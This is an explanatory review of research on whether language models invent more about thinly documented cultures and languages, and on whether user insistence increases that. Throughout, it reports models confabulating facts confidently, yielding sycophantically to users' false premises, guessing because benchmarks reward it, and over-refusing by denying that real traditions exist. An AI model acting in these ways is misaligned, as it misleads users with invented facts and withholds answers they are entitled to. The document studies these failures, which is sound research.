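# Do language models invent more about underrepresented cultures, and does user pressure make it worse?

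## What counts as confabulation, thin knowledge and pressure

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A great deal of that text is in English, while many languages and traditions supply almost none. Models sometimes fill the gaps by inventing customs, dishes, songs or people, which they describe in the same assured tone as real ones. Researchers want to know whether this happens more often with cultures about which little text exists, and whether it happens more often still when a user assumes or insists that something exists.

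In an invented example, a user asks a language model for three traditional harvest songs from a small mountain valley. The model replies that it has no reliable information about songs from there. The user insists that the songs exist, because a grandmother used to sing them, and asks again. The model then gives three titles, each with a line about the day villagers sing it, but nothing in its training text supports any of them. The user may be right about the grandmother, and the valley may have dozens of harvest songs, but the model has still made up the titles.

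### Confabulation and abstention

A confabulation is a fluent, specific statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis. Many papers call this hallucination. One reason to prefer "confabulation", given in *Confabulation* (2024), is that hallucination is a disorder of perception, so the word suggests that a model has sensory experiences. Clinicians use "confabulation" for the false stories that some patients tell to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. The harvest songs come closest to what clinicians call provoked confabulation, in which a person is asked a question they cannot answer and answers anyway. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses this idea to build test data.

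Some researchers define confabulation more narrowly, and their definitions conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, apply almost the reverse test. They reword the question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". They call it a confabulation only if every variant produces a confident wrong answer. A wrong answer about sotorasib is therefore a semantic illusion under their test, because the model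 gives the right one on other tries.

The broad definition covers both cases, but it does not distinguish between a fact the model lacks and one it fails to retrieve. This matters because Kim and colleagues found that existing remedies work far better on failures of retrieval. Their distinction between confident error and admitted ignorance is more important for comparing cultures, and researchers often skip it. In Kim and colleagues' audit of papers from five major conferences, only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work.

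An abstention is an answer that declines to give the requested fact, such as "I don't know" or "I can find no such festival". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this literature, defines the term more broadly to include hedged answers and refusals on safety grounds. It also describes partial abstention, in which the model says it cannot answer and then guesses. A grader who looks only for an invented title will mark that reply as a confabulation, whereas Kim and colleagues would classify it as expressed uncertainty.

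The opposite fault is over-refusal, in which a model that could have answered a question about something real abstains or denies that the thing exists. Denials about little-recorded traditions need particular care. "There is no such festival" is false if the festival exists, and a grader with a search engine may be no more able than the model to find out.

### Thin knowledge

A model has thin knowledge of a subject when it has seen few or no reliable texts about it. The knowledge boundary is the line between what it can answer reliably and what it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, defines three such boundaries, each inside the next. The innermost contains what the model gets right in every wording that testers try. The second contains everything in the model's parameters that at least one wording can bring out. The widest contains everything that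 people know and can put into questions and answers. A song title that the model gives correctly in the valley's own language but misses in English falls between the first and second boundaries. A title that only the villagers know falls between the second and third, so no rewording will get it from the model, and a song that never existed falls outside all three.

A model that recognized the limits of its knowledge well would abstain more often where its knowledge was thin, and would not confabulate more. It would be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence would match how often it was right. The survey reports that models are instead commonly found to express high confidence on unfamiliar topics. Training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance gives some reason to expect this.

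Models can have thin knowledge of a language or culture even when many people speak it or belong to it. A low-resource language has little digital text for training. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 languages into four resource levels and places Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers, in the lowest. An underrepresented culture is a people, region or tradition about which the training data contain little in any language, so a village custom in rural France can qualify even though French has plenty of text.

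Even well-documented cultures have topics that little is written about. *CARE* (2025) compared search results and found that the native language generally gave better material on named things and literature, while English gave better material on everyday norms. One of the paper's questions is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. The paper suggests that people who grew up with a habit may seldom think to write it down, whereas foreigners ask about it.

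### The language of the question and the culture asked about

*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that varies the language of a question separately from the culture it asks about. For example, a question about the age at which American children start preschool can be asked in English or in Sundanese, a language of West Java, and so can the same question about children in West Java. A study that compares only the English question about America with the Sundanese question about West Java changes both language and culture, so it cannot show whether a model fails because it reads Sundanese badly or because it has seen little about West Java.

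The two effects can even work in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and local matters, in English and in the local language. They estimated each model's ability on a common scale that adjusts for question difficulty. For Telugu and Nepali together, ability on general questions was 1.22 units lower in the local language than in English, but on local questions it was only 0.27 lower. The difference of 0.95 is an advantage for the local language on local questions, which the models' weaker command of that language hides in the raw scores. Because the test counts right answers from a fixed list of options, it measures access to knowledge and cannot detect invention.

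Some studies use the language of the prompt as a proxy for the culture. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) does this but acknowledges that the proxy is noisy. For example, someone who writes in Bengali may be asking about New York.

### Forms of pressure

Pressure is anything in the user's words that pushes towards an answer. Starting from a question with none, the forms are these, in the order of how openly the user pushes:

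- A neutral question leaves existence open: "Does the valley have harvest songs, and do you know any titles?"
- A presupposing question takes it for granted: "Which three harvest songs do people in the valley sing?"
- A stated false claim asserts something untrue: "The valley's main harvest song is about a white goat. What is its title?", where no such song exists.
- An objection disputes an answer that the model has given, with or without a reason.
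- Insistence after a denial repeats that the thing exists when the model has already abstained or denied it. The grandmother's grandchild did this.

A later form of pressure does not necessarily affect a model more than an earlier one, and the same form can vary a good deal in strength. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) keeps a claim about universal basic income fixed and changes who makes it, from a student to an economist to a Nobel laureate speaking with absolute certainty. For a question about a culture, the natural equivalent is a user who says they come from that culture.

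This is awkward because people who come from a place usually do know more about it. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) argues that a presupposition on its own only signals how confident the user is, so it carries no information about the world. Testimony can carry such information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that one should judge a model's change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. In their experiments, four frontier models adopted a wrong answer more often when an apparently credible source backed it than when the user did, so part of what looks like deference is a response to evidence. By their standard, the grandmother is some evidence that the valley has harvest songs but not for any particular title, so a sensible reply would accept that the songs exist and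 still decline to name three.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or yielding to the user against the evidence or against the model's own earlier answer. Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly for factual matters, as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false. This works for well-known facts, so they measure deference to false claims on questions that the models first answer correctly. It works badly for thin knowledge, because a model that cannot tell whether a festival exists cannot recognise a false claim about it, yet can still give way by moving from "I don't know" to an invented date. Experts also disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy, although 94.3% of the 106 surveyed by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* called it a significant problem. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 dealt with open capitulation on checkable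 claims and only 11 with leaving a user's false premise uncorrected, which is the failure that a presupposing question mostly invites.

How long the user keeps pushing also affects the result. In *SPINE*, a benchmark by Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), a second language model plays a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, starting from a question with a false premise. On 100 such questions about general facts, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 25 by the fifth turn and on 65 by the last. These totals include cases in which the model did not state the correct position even in its first reply, which Tang and colleagues report separately as ignorance. GPT-5.6 Terra had only 2 such cases, but Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, had 37 among its 57 failures within five turns. Without those 37, Olmo gave way on 20 of the 63 questions where it had first stated the correct position, or 32%. *Authority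 Bias in Language Models* (2026) calculates its rate this way, counting only conversations in which the model first resisted. Whether these cases are excluded will matter most for thinly documented subjects, where first-reply ignorance is likely to be common.

### What to divide by

The confabulation rate is the share of a model's answers, or sometimes of its words, that are confabulated. Three denominators are in use for answers, and they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 100 questions about a well-documented culture and 100 about a thinly documented one, and every wrong answer is a confabulation.

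| | Well documented | Thinly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 81 | 30 |
| Wrong | 9 | 30 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 9% (9 of 100) | 30% (30 of 100) |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 10% (9 of 90) | 50% (30 of 60) |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 47% (9 of 19) | 43% (30 of 70) |

By the first two measures the model confabulates far more about the thinly documented culture. By the last it confabulates slightly less.

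*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) calculates its overall hallucination rate as a share of all questions, which shows users how often a question will get a false answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) removes abstentions from the denominator of its main rate, which then shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. Their rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, and it can differ between models with the same accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting each got 39% of their questions right, but their rates were 64% and 81%. The rate does not measure how often the model lacks the answer, which in the table happens 70 times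 for the thinly documented culture and 19 times for the other. Someone from the thinly documented culture therefore gets more than three times as many false answers, even though the rate is slightly lower for that culture.

When testers ask about something they have invented, the only correct responses are to abstain or to say it doesn't exist. Any attempt to answer is a confabulation, so the confabulation rate among attempted questions is 100% by construction, and only the rate among all questions is informative. A model that abstains from everything never confabulates, and Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would have come fourth of 36 on their main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A low confabulation rate therefore means little without the over-refusal rate.

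### The combined effect

Suppose that in the same example, pressure raises the share of all questions with a confabulated answer from 9% to 15% for the well-documented culture and from 30% to 50% for the thinly documented one. The thinly documented culture has the larger increase in percentage points (20 versus 6), but both rates have risen by the same factor, five thirds. Whether pressure affects the thinly documented culture more therefore depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio.

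Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) defines the combined effect on the difference scale as the rate with both factors present, minus the rate with each factor alone, plus the rate with neither. Here that is 50 − 30 − 15 + 9, or 14 percentage points more than the two separate effects add up to. On the ratio scale, the combined effect is the rate with both factors times the rate with neither, divided by the product of the other two rates. This gives (50 × 9) / (30 × 15), which is exactly 1, meaning no combined effect. Logistic regression, a common statistical method, uses a third scale, the odds. Pressure multiplies the odds by about 1.8 for the well-documented culture and 2.3 for the other, so on this scale there is again a combined effect.

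The same pattern appears in real data. In figures that VanderWeele and Knol reprint, smoking and asbestos together raise the risk of lung cancer by more than the sum of their separate effects but less than the product. They also point out that if two factors each have an effect, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. So once we know that thin knowledge and pressure each raise the rate, saying that they "interact" without naming the scale adds almost nothing.

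They recommend always using the difference to judge harm, because it counts cases. In the example, 100 questions under pressure produce 20 additional falsehoods about one culture and 6 about the other, and the equal ratio does not reduce the harm to the people who receive the 20. Ratios are also limited because a rate cannot exceed 100%. A rate already above 60% cannot rise by a factor of five thirds, so a model that confabulates very often about a culture will look resistant to pressure when measured by the ratio, however badly it behaves.

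Anyone who claims that models invent more about underrepresented cultures "especially under pressure" must specify the denominator and whether the comparison is in percentage points, ratios or odds. Supporting the claim also requires testing the same model on both well-represented and underrepresented cultures, with and without pressure. A study that pressures models only on thinly documented subjects can show that pressure increases invention there, but not that the effect is stronger than elsewhere.

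## Theory: why sparse training data should lead models to invent answers

The best-known explanation of why language models invent facts comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into a chatbot. They argue that pretraining leads to inventions about rarely mentioned facts even if the text contains no errors, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

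### Facts that appear only once

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule, so a model can learn them only by seeing them stated. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model that has learned that a festival always falls on the first full moon of autumn can work out its date for any year. But if a village chose 9 May for its festival for reasons nobody remembers, the model has to have seen the date.

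In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of the result using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Suppose someone samples statements about festival dates at random, and 40% of them concern a festival that appears nowhere else in the sample. Turing's estimate is that about 40% of further statements would concern festivals missing from the sample. A base model imitates the text it learned from, so it supplies dates for such festivals about as often as people do. It can only guess, and for each festival only one of the 365 possible dates is right. It could say "I don't know", but people seldom write that. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post about the paper, notes that text beginning "The birthday of X is" tends to continue with a date.

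The 2025 paper reaches the result by a more general route, which turns the model into a judge of whether statements are true. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The test for the judge is an equal mix of true statements and random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

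where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model must generate that error at least twice as often as it turns up in the test. If the judge rejects true statements, then some real text consists of statements that the model rates as improbable. A calibrated model has to produce improbable statements about as often as real text contains them, and when errors far outnumber truths, most of the improbable statements it produces will be errors.

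Here, a model is calibrated if statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold make up the same share of its own output as of real text. This is different from its stated confidence matching its accuracy. The difference between the two shares is δ, and pretraining pushes it towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

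### The bound for two sets of festivals

For arbitrary facts, the bound takes a form that one can calculate. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, and s is the share of them whose question no other statement answers. E is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 when the answer is a day of the year. The error rate is the share of all questions, including those the model declines, that it answers wrongly. Questions come up with the same frequency as in the training data. The proof assumes error-free text, correct answers that are random and independent of one another, and a single way of writing each answer. It counts "I don't know" as a valid response.

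Take two invented sets of festival dates. In the first, 5% of the statements are the only mention of their festival's date, and in the second 40% are. With perfect calibration (δ = 0), the guaranteed minimum error rates are:

| Training statements in each set | 5% seen once | 40% seen once |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 1 million | no guarantee | 27.7% |
| 100 million | 3.0% | 38.0% |

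In the last row, for example, the second figure is 40 − 0.5 − 1.5 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum. With 100 million statements, the best such model would err on at most 5.1% of questions about the first set and 40.0% about the second.

In the first row, with only 10,000 statements, the sample-size term is 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing for underrepresented cultures with that little text. Turing's estimate still holds on average, so one should still expect a calibrated model to do far worse on the second set, but the theorem no longer proves it. Pooling many cultures makes N large enough, but the resulting minimum applies to their average, not to any one culture.

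The theory also gives only a minimum, and the actual rate can be higher. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as the theory would suggest, but they have often invented book and article references, even though real references tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models storing such information poorly. Models could therefore invent a lot about a well-documented culture too.

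Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, and Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely support it. When Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated a model by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, the model hallucinated less.

The assumption that training text is free of errors is least plausible where a culture's only written record is a traveller's account. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could contain. By that definition, a true custom known only by word of mouth counts as a hallucination, and the traveller's mistake counts as a fact. The later version separates truth from error but still assumes that all the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues expect false text to raise the error rate.

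### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead of guessing, but most tests give developers little reason to do so. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so it beats a blank however small *p* is. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

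Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that gives far more wrong answers, as happens on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

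Their remedy is to tell the model what a wrong answer costs. For a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), and a blank still scores 0. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 (the 2025 preprint mistakenly lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2). If a model has 80% confidence in a festival's date, its expected score at the 0.75 threshold is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At the 0.9 threshold, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain.

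The rule helps only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring in each question. At the two higher thresholds, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Accuracy tests reward guessing least when a model knows nothing about the subject. A random date for an unknown festival earns 1/365 of a point on average, while a hunch that is right 40% of the time earns 0.4. The tests could still lead a model to invent dates for unknown festivals, but only if the habit of answering carries over from subjects it half knows, which does not follow from the argument about scoring.

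### Why agreement pays

Preference training gives models a second reason to invent answers, one that depends on what the user says. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. They described the answers by 23 features and fitted a regression that correctly predicted people's choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

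More recent work suggests that this preference is modest and often reasonable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far answers agreed with the user in three datasets. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer, by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

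Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two further sources of agreement. First, developers increasingly use a language model instead of people as the judge, and instructing it to value something as harmless as supportiveness can lead it to reward validation. In a small model trained this way, inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the judge prioritised such values and 36.9% when it prioritised their opposites. The researchers had chosen the values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Second, after training, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

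A modest bias in the reward can still change behaviour a good deal, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much. Let *p* now be the probability that the model, before preference training, endorses a false belief that the user states or implies. Under idealised training, *p* changes by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights that training gives to agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. An answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. If agreement earns more weight, training makes the model more sycophantic, and if correction earns more, training makes it less so. To see which is more common, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's, and scored agreeing and correcting replies with public reward models. Agreement earned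 the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so on most of them the reward favoured correction.

### Thin knowledge under pressure

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) connects the two causes. It is close to zero when a model is sure that the user is wrong, and largest when the model is undecided. Suppose that training gives agreement three times the weight of correction, which the formula implies would triple the odds of agreeing. If a user asks about a festival that does not exist, the chance that the model accepts it would rise from 2% to 5.8% for a well-documented region, and from 50% to 75% for a thinly documented one.

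Training increases false answers by far more percentage points in the thinly documented region (25 versus 3.8). As a ratio, the increase is smaller there (1.5 times versus 2.9 times), and in odds it is the same by construction. A neutral question conveys no belief to agree with, so this mechanism doesn't affect the answers to it, which widens the gap between neutral questions and those that apply pressure. The theory therefore supports "especially under pressure" when the effect is measured by additional false answers, but not on every scale.

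The prediction depends on the model being undecided, but a model that knows little may still strongly favour one response. If a base model already supplies a date 95% of the time, because that is how texts about festivals usually continue, tripling the odds only raises the rate to 98.3%. The model would confabulate heavily with or without preference training. The example also assumes that the reward favours agreement equally for both regions. The reward may favour agreement more for the thinly documented region, since raters who know nothing about a region cannot tell a correct denial from a wrong one.

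### What the theory leaves open

None of this shows that a chatbot must confabulate more where its training data are sparse. Kalai and colleagues argue, against some commentators, that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Such a program is miscalibrated in their sense, and the bound gives the minimum miscalibration, δ. In the example with 100 million statements, a model that made no errors would need a δ of at least 3 points for the first set of festivals and 38 for the second. Post-training would have to correct much more for the second set, but the theorem does not rule out success.

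Having less knowledge can make it easier for a model to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply abstain, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Confabulation might therefore peak for cultures that a model has partial knowledge of, and be lower for those it has almost no knowledge of. That would require the model to detect that a subject is unfamiliar, which researchers have investigated by looking at models' internal signals.

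The bound also doesn't apply to festivals that a tester has made up. It holds only when users ask questions in the same proportions as they occur in the training data, and a made-up festival never occurs in error-free text.

One of the two objections that *Paper close reading* raises to the account of post-training is that leading models now hallucinate less, even though their benchmark scores have kept rising. That is odd if chasing those scores sustains hallucination. The post's author had read only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, and acknowledged that the rest might answer both objections. The paper opens with a model inventing three birthdays for Kalai. When the post's author repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both answered that they did not know. DeepSeek's default model still invented dates, but it answered that it did not know when the prompt offered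 that option.

The *Nature* version accepts that hallucination rates have fallen substantially and argues that accuracy scores hold back further progress. In its experiment, each model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when scoring deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. The experiment shows that accuracy scores create an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the remaining hallucination that incentive causes.

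The other objection is that the argument does not separate gaps in the model's knowledge from gaps in the grader's. A rater or reward model that cannot check a plausible falsehood may prefer it to "I don't know", and training will then reinforce it. This could matter a great deal for underrepresented cultures, because few raters can check details such as the date of a village festival. In that case sparse documentation would lead to more invention even if the model could detect its own guesses, and changing how benchmarks score "I don't know" would not fix the problem.

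## Measurements that vary the language of the question

Comparing confabulation across languages requires checking answers in each language, and few people can do that in Sindhi or Icelandic. Researchers have therefore trained programs to find the false parts of an answer. Two recent studies took this approach and got conflicting results. The first covers 30 languages and found no relation between a language's confabulation rate and how much text it has online. The second covers four languages and found that models do far worse in Icelandic than in English.

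### Thirty languages and one detector

The first study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), took articles from the Wikipedias of 30 languages, not including English, and used GPT-4 to write two questions about each article. This gave 51,133 questions from 25,685 articles. Eleven open models from six families, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered the questions from memory.

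The detector is a modified version of the model Llama-3-8B. It reads the opening section of the article and then the answer, and labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as sound or false. Its training data consists of about 30,000 English passages with deliberate errors, machine-translated into all 30 languages. The errors include wrong names and invented events, but also opinions and claims that the article does not confirm. A true statement can therefore count against a model if the article confirms it only after the opening section.

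Averaged over all languages, 7% to 12% of tokens were false, depending on the model. Hebrew had the highest rate, 16.81%, and Sindhi had the lowest, 5.83%, although the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. The rate did not correlate with a language's number of Wikipedia articles or with its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers contained more false tokens in total, but answer length did not correlate with the rate either.

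Models that officially support more languages had higher rates, with a correlation of 0.88. Gemma, which officially supports only English, had the lowest rates, while EuroLLM supports 35 languages. The gap between small and large models was also wider among models that support more languages, as one would expect if languages share limited capacity in a small model. But the p-value of 0.049 implies that the correlation was calculated from only five data points, and models from different developers differ in many ways besides the number of languages they support.

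### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The detector misses some false tokens and flags some sound ones, so ul Islam and colleagues correct its count:

estimated rate = (flagged tokens × precision) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are false, and recall is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and the detector flags 800, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 75%. Then 720 of the flagged tokens are false, and they make up three quarters of all the false tokens. The model therefore wrote 960 false tokens, which is 9.6% of its output.

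To estimate precision and recall, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers in each language and plant errors in them. Working backwards from the published rates shows roughly how much the detector flagged before the correction:

| | Hebrew | Sindhi |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens flagged (approximate) | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Precision | 82.75% | 82.00% |
| Recall | 32.97% | 69.38% |
| Precision divided by recall | 2.51 | 1.18 |
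| Estimated rate | 16.81% | 5.83% |

The two languages are less than 2 percentage points apart before the correction and 11 points apart after it. The correction may be right, since a detector that finds only a third of the false tokens needs a large one. But Hebrew's top ranking then depends mostly on a single recall figure, measured on errors that GPT-4 inserted.

The formula also assumes that precision is the same in the test passages as in ordinary answers, which is unlikely. For example, suppose a detector flags 70% of false tokens and 5% of sound ones. In a test passage where 40 of every 100 tokens are false, it flags 28 false tokens and 3 sound ones, so its precision is 90%. In ordinary answers where 5 of every 100 tokens are false, it flags 3.5 false tokens and 4.75 sound ones, so its precision is only 42%. With the precision from the test, the formula would give a rate of 10.6% when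 the true rate is 5%. The size of this error depends on how often the detector flags sound tokens, which may well differ between languages.

Paid annotators also marked the errors in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The detector's precision in German was 58% when measured against their labels and 92% against GPT-4's. Using the human labels instead of GPT-4's lowers the estimated rates for German by about a quarter and raises those for Arabic and Turkish by about a tenth. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.83, and ul Islam and colleagues cite this to justify relying on GPT-4's labels in the other 25 languages.

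That check is weaker than it looks because both sets of estimates start from the same flagged tokens, so they would correlate to some extent whatever the annotators did. Annotators also had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4 in a trial to take part. All five languages have plenty of text. The researchers left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test data. The lack of correlation therefore applies only to languages that GPT-4 writes reasonably well.

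### Icelandic, with the article supplied

In the second study, Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, introduce a test called MultiWikiQHalluA. They gave five models a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears word for word in the article, with 1,000 test questions in each of four languages. A small classifier, trained separately for each language on false answers that GPT-5-mini had written, then marked the parts of each answer that the article did not support. These are the shares of answers with at least one marked token (the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters):

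| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

All five models have the same order of languages, and it matches how much training text each language is likely to have.

The two studies test different abilities. A model that is given the article does not need to know the subject, so its mistakes mostly reflect how well it reads and writes the language. A high rate in Icelandic is therefore evidence that the model's Icelandic is weak, but it does not show whether the model knows little about Iceland. The models in the 30-language study also had to remember the facts.

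The studies also use different denominators. Measured by tokens, as in the 30-language study, Qwen3-0.6B's rates are 3% in English, 9% in German, 17% in Danish and 36% in Icelandic. Measuring by answers keeps the languages in the same order but changes the gaps considerably. The model's Icelandic rate is about twice its Danish rate by tokens, but only 1.15 times as high by answers.

Counting false tokens can also make a weak model look good, because "I don't know" and vague filler contain none. Ul Islam and colleagues read 60 German and Arabic answers from one model and found that 5% were "I don't know" and 10% repeated words or sentences. Nobody checked whether models abstained or padded their answers more often in Sindhi. If they did, that would lower the hallucination rate for Sindhi without making the facts they did state any more reliable.

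### Words that split into many tokens

Models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, and this happens most in languages with little training text. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) measures this as fertility, the average number of tokens per word. In mBERT, an early multilingual model, fertility was lowest for English and much higher for Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish.

Thoresen and Smart warn that splitting words into more tokens may inflate token-level rates in such languages. The rate rises only if the extra splitting affects false words more than others, which is plausible for names. If every word split into twice as many tokens, the false tokens and the total would both double, and the rate would stay the same. Suppose a ten-word answer contains one invented name. If the name takes 2 tokens and each other word takes 1, the rate is 2 in 11, or 18%. If the name takes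 6 tokens and each other word takes 2, the rate is 6 in 24, or 25%, for the same mistake.

The effect on answer-level rates could be larger, because a single marked token is enough to count an answer as bad. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of sound tokens, independently of one another, it will count about 10% of good 10-token answers as bad. That share rises to about 22% if the same answers take 25 tokens in another language.

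Splitting words into more tokens may also make the models themselves less accurate. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared fertility (tokens per word) with accuracy for ten models in five subjects, and in all 50 comparisons accuracy was lower where fertility was higher. In the 12 comparisons that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. But languages with high fertility also tend to have little training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

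### How much detector error could explain

Thoresen and Smart do not correct their rates for classifier mistakes, and they warn that false positives may be more common in lower-resource languages. They report the classifier's accuracy for Danish and German, where it mislabelled about 10% of test tokens. That is more than the rates they measured for the four larger models, which were 7–8% of tokens in Danish and 3–5% in German.

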